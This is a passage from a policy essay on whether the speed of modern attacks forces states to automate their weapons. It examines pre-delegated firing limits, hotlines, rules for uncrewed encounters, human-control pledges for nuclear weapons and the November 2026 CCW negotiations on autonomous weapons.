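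Dispersal and hardening have also worked. Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and mobile air-defence batteries shortly before Russia invaded in February 2022, and some of Russia's opening strikes hit places they had just left. Russia's bombers were standing in the open when Ukraine attacked them in Operation Spiderweb, so shelters would probably have saved more of them than a quicker reaction would have. However, shelters cost money, and dispersed units need guards, fuel and mechanics at every site. Dispersed units also rely more on communications, which an enemy can jam.

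### Who cannot absorb the first minutes

A small state gets much less from these measures. If it has four trucks and 12 decoys, the ratio of decoys to trucks is the same as before, but the rival can now fire six missiles at every object. The chance that at least one truck survives is about one in 4,000. The state would need hundreds of decoys to protect its four trucks, and might have nowhere to put them.

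A small state may also have too little territory to retreat into. In wargames that RAND published in 2016, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian or Latvian capital within 60 hours. Those states could not count on losing ground at first and recovering later. But 60 hours is plenty of time for people to make decisions, and the defenders in the games mainly lacked troops and heavy weapons. A small state can therefore have an excellent reason to fear a fast defeat without having a reason to remove people from its decisions.

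The case for machine speed is stronger if the state has a single critical target, such as its only large port or a dam above its capital. The state cannot hide the dam or risk losing it, so the defence has to work immediately. Even then, automation may not be enough. If 20 missiles attack the dam and the defence stops each with 90% probability, the chance that at least one gets through is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Preparing a second port or a reserve command post may protect the state better than faster interceptors would, but the argument for automatic interception still holds for targets it cannot duplicate, such as the dam.

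### Deciding before the attack

Premise 4 is about defences that wait for people. A crew does not have to wait if its commander has already decided what the system may shoot at. With this kind of pre-delegation, a machine still takes the last step, but within limits of place, time and target type that a person has set. The captain of the ship in the earlier missile example might give this order:

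- **Place:** fire only at objects within 15 km of the ship and below 100 metres.
- **Time:** return to manual control after three hours.
- **Target:** fire only at objects that approach faster than 250 metres per second.
- **Number:** use no more than 20 interceptors without a new order.

The height limit alone would have protected Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying at more than 3,000 metres. The time limit reduces the risk from false tracks. If a battery makes one mistaken shot per 1,000 hours, as assumed earlier, using automatic mode only during ten one-hour raids in a month cuts its chance of a mistaken shot that month from 51% to about 1%.

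An enemy may learn the limits and try to avoid them, but in this case doing so gives the crew more time. A missile that slows to 240 metres per second takes almost two minutes to cover the 28 km from the horizon. If it keeps its speed of 850 metres per second but flies at an altitude of 120 metres, the ship's radar can detect it about 64 km away, or 75 seconds before it arrives. The captain has therefore automated the defence against roughly those attacks that people are too slow to handle.

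Patriot crews cannot use a height limit, because ballistic missiles descend through the airspace where aircraft fly. Limits can also be wrong, like the American rule in 1988 that every track from Iran was an "unknown assumed enemy". If the limit is on the number of interceptors, an attacker can use it up by sending 20 decoys ahead of the real missiles, and the crew must then be ready to issue a new order within seconds.

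### Automatic interception, human retaliation

A state can also accept premise 4 for interception and reject it for any action after that. Country A could let its 200 interceptor drones fire automatically but require an officer to approve any attack on country B's territory. It would keep the two kinds of weapon on separate control systems, so that no signal from the interceptors could launch a strike. This would keep A's response multiplier close to zero.

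How much A loses by waiting for human approval depends on where its strike weapons are. Suppose one of B's trucks releases 48 drones, one every three seconds, and A's officer needs two minutes to approve an attack on it. The truck will be empty in under two and a half minutes. If A's nearest strike drone is ten minutes away, it will arrive too late to stop any of the launches, even if no approval is needed. Automating the approval would help only if the truck drove off between the tenth and the twelfth minute.

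If A's strike drones were already circling one minute from the truck, removing the officer would matter more. An automatic attack would arrive after 20 launches and prevent the other 28, whereas an attack that waited for the officer's approval would arrive after the last launch. Keeping the officer would then be a real military disadvantage. But to prevent those 28 launches, A would have to keep armed drones close to B's launchers throughout a crisis, with permission to attack without approval, and B would have good reason to shoot at them first.

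The arrangement fails if the interceptors hit something other than a weapon. If A's swarm shot down one of B's crewed aircraft by mistake, B might retaliate even though A had not attacked its territory. B also cannot easily verify that A keeps the two systems separate, and A could connect them during a war. So the separation reduces the risk of accidental escalation more than it reduces B's suspicion.

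### Pauses and hotlines

A state can build a pause into its own forces, although nobody has the authority to pause a whole war as the exchange paused trading for five seconds during the Flash Crash. After an unexplained incident, the state's launchers could wait 30 minutes before accepting an order to fire, while its interceptors keep working. If both sides did this, an exchange of fire that would take machines two seconds would take an hour. The pause weakens premise 2 because a faster computer gives no advantage while the launchers are waiting.

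A pause gives the rival half an hour without retaliation. The state with 180 decoys could easily accept that, but a state whose launchers might not survive that long could not. Pauses therefore work best for states that have already made their forces hard to destroy.

Leaders can use the time that a pause creates to talk over a hotline. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which important messages took hours to arrive. A hotline costs little, but both sides have to use it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. A hotline also could not affect the 32-second missile attack itself, but it could help with the decision about what to do next.

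In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

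The channel was still under construction in November. According to Report.az, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own AI models. That description fits a model that breaks into foreign computers better than a drone swarm that strays across a border. A government also cannot report an incident it has not detected, and its rival may suspect that a claim of accident is an excuse for a deliberate attack.

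In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who takes part in an unofficial US-China dialogue, proposes a separate military hotline. Jiang warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. If he is right, the hotline needs to be paired with a pause in the exchange, which may otherwise be over before anyone can use the line.

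### Rules for uncrewed encounters

In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, near the American ship operating it. China returned it five days later. Neither side fired, and no sailor was in danger, but the two governments had no agreed rules on how to treat each other's uncrewed vehicles. An encounter between two armed uncrewed vehicles could cause a more serious dispute.

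Horowitz and Scharre proposed such rules in a 2021 CNAS paper on confidence-building measures, which are steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely without limiting the size of anyone's forces. They modelled their proposed agreement for autonomous systems on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their ships and aircraft would not simulate attacks on each other and would signal their intentions. The two navies met every year to discuss violations. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are and keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas.

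These rules mainly address the escalation that may follow from premise 3, the rival's use of fast machines. For example, each side could program its vessels to keep a minimum distance and to turn away if they lose contact with their operators. B would then have less reason to treat an approaching drone as the start of an attack. Software might follow such rules more consistently than captains do, if the programmers foresaw the situation.

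The rules have only minor drawbacks in peacetime. Each side reveals a little about how its machines behave, which a rival could exploit. If one side's vessels always turn away at 500 metres, the other can push them out of a disputed area by sailing towards them. The rules would probably collapse once a war started, so they can help to prevent an accidental war but give a navy no reason to trust its enemy during one.

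### Promises of human control

Promises about nuclear weapons address premise 3 in the area where a mistake would do the most harm. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep people in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should retain control over such decisions. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have readily disavowed a launch by AI but have not yet made formal commitments against it.

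Efforts to go further have had mixed results. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusively human control of nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that none of the nuclear-armed states supported the resolution, saying its language was vague. The Russian outlet also reports, citing the South China Morning Post, that the United States, Russia and China discussed an agreement on human control at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026.

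Few leaders want a machine to take the decision from them, so a nuclear state gives up very little by making a pledge of this kind, and the pledge changes little. It does not cover software used to warn a president of incoming missiles, and a false warning could lead a person to launch. Jiang would therefore also ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems, and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks against them. Both proposals would do more than a launch pledge to calm a state that fears losing control of its forces in the first minutes of a war.

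Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had spoken of working together to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

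If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement fits the separation between interception and retaliation fairly well. Shooting down one missile is hardly a major operation, but bombing the base that launched it might be. Nobody has said where the boundary lies, though, and the word "involved" also covers an officer who approves a list of 500 targets without reading it. Jiang wants the two countries to define meaningful human control together, so that they cannot use the same words for very different practices.

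### What a treaty would leave automatic

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has tried to draft elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This includes systems for which a person has set the target parameters and systems that destroy only objects.

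A Phalanx gun in automatic mode meets this description. The draft dealt with this by allowing for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which states could use to exempt missile defences. Under the controls it listed for the systems it covered, commanders should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and should be able to deactivate the weapon in time. These limits are almost the same as those in the captain's order, so a navy that already practises bounded pre-delegation would have little to change.

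In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus that had carried soldiers would not qualify, because it might be carrying civilians again when the weapon struck. The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

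The ICRC's proposal would keep automatic missile defence legal without a special exemption, but would ban weapons that automatically target soldiers. This distinction fairly closely matches the safety record of automatic fire.

However, the proposal is meant to protect people and does not distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones. If A retrained its interceptors to attack B's parked fighters, their targets would still be military by nature. A Harpy drone, which searches for radars, would meet the same criterion. Such a treaty could save many civilians and soldiers while doing little to convince B that A's swarm was harmless.

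### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria's delegate complained soon afterwards that a few delegations had made "fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The ICRC had already objected in August that the draft no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature and included no ban on weapons that target people. Both still wanted states to use the experts' work as the basis for a treaty.

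The decision fell to the CCW's five-yearly review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding agreement, Khaama Press reports. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners had asked for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within one year (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

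The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could have blocked it. Russia had said in September that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm in war. It also wanted each state to decide how to keep people in control. Türkiye also opposed a binding agreement, and insisted that the text did not require "constant direct human control" (United Nations).

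The American government argued in 2018 that automated targeting could spare civilians, and Trump now opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Neither of these stated reasons is that a faster enemy leaves a state no choice but to automate. Diplomats may have motives they don't state, but a government that objects to new law in general would probably still object if speed were no longer a problem.

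The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an international instrument instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group has a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, it must also advise states in 2028 on whether to make the instrument legally binding.

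Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity, and reminded them that in October 163 countries in a General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations (Anews). The mandate does not yet restrain anyone, so a state considering automation in December 2026 had no more reason to trust its rival than in October.

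Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua, citing The Guardian. This is surprising for a country that is automating its weapons during a war, but Ukraine may have expected a protocol to let it keep most of what it uses. Under the ICRC's proposal, its drones could still attack other drones and tanks without a human decision.

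### Whether limits bind only the scrupulous

The usual objection to such agreements is that only honest states will obey them. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries there signed the summit's pledge, although it was not legally binding. The United States and China did not sign. Around 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a vaguer text at earlier summits.

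The ICRC (2026) replies that treaties have successfully banned or restricted other weapons, including biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. The landmine treaty is a mixed example. States negotiated it outside the CCW in 1997, after consensus there had produced only weak rules, and most of the world joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave because they feared Russia. Their decision supports the objection, since they had come to think the treaty was weakening them against a neighbour that had not joined it.

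A better reply is that the objection is weaker the less an honest state gives up. In the earlier game, restraint made sense only if the rival was at least 50% likely to restrain itself too, because restraining alone was worth 0 and automating was worth 1. If the treaty lets the state keep automatic interception, restraining alone might be worth 0.8, and the minimum probability falls to 0.2 ÷ (1 + 0.2), or about 17%. The state could then honour the treaty even if it thought its rival would probably cheat.

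Some limits on automation are worth adopting even if a rival does not adopt them. An air-defence battery that leaves automatic mode after each raid is less likely to shoot down its own side's aircraft, and an enemy that ignores this rule gains no advantage and has more accidents. Governments can adopt such limits without a treaty, though a treaty might push them to do so sooner.

Perry World House also answers the related complaint that technology changes too fast for agreements. It argues that agreements only need to keep up with how quickly militaries can absorb AI, which is slow enough for an agreement made now to remain useful for years. This argument is more convincing for nuclear command than for Ukraine's front line, where a new version of a drone can appear within days.

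The objection is strongest for weapons that search for and attack people or vehicles on land. A state that honestly gave them up might face large numbers of them from its enemy, and inspectors would struggle to prove that the enemy was cheating. But giving them up has little to do with the missile that arrives in 32 seconds. A state that refuses may have sound military reasons, such as jamming or a shortage of soldiers, and would have to defend those reasons without claiming that the speed of the attack had forced it to automate.
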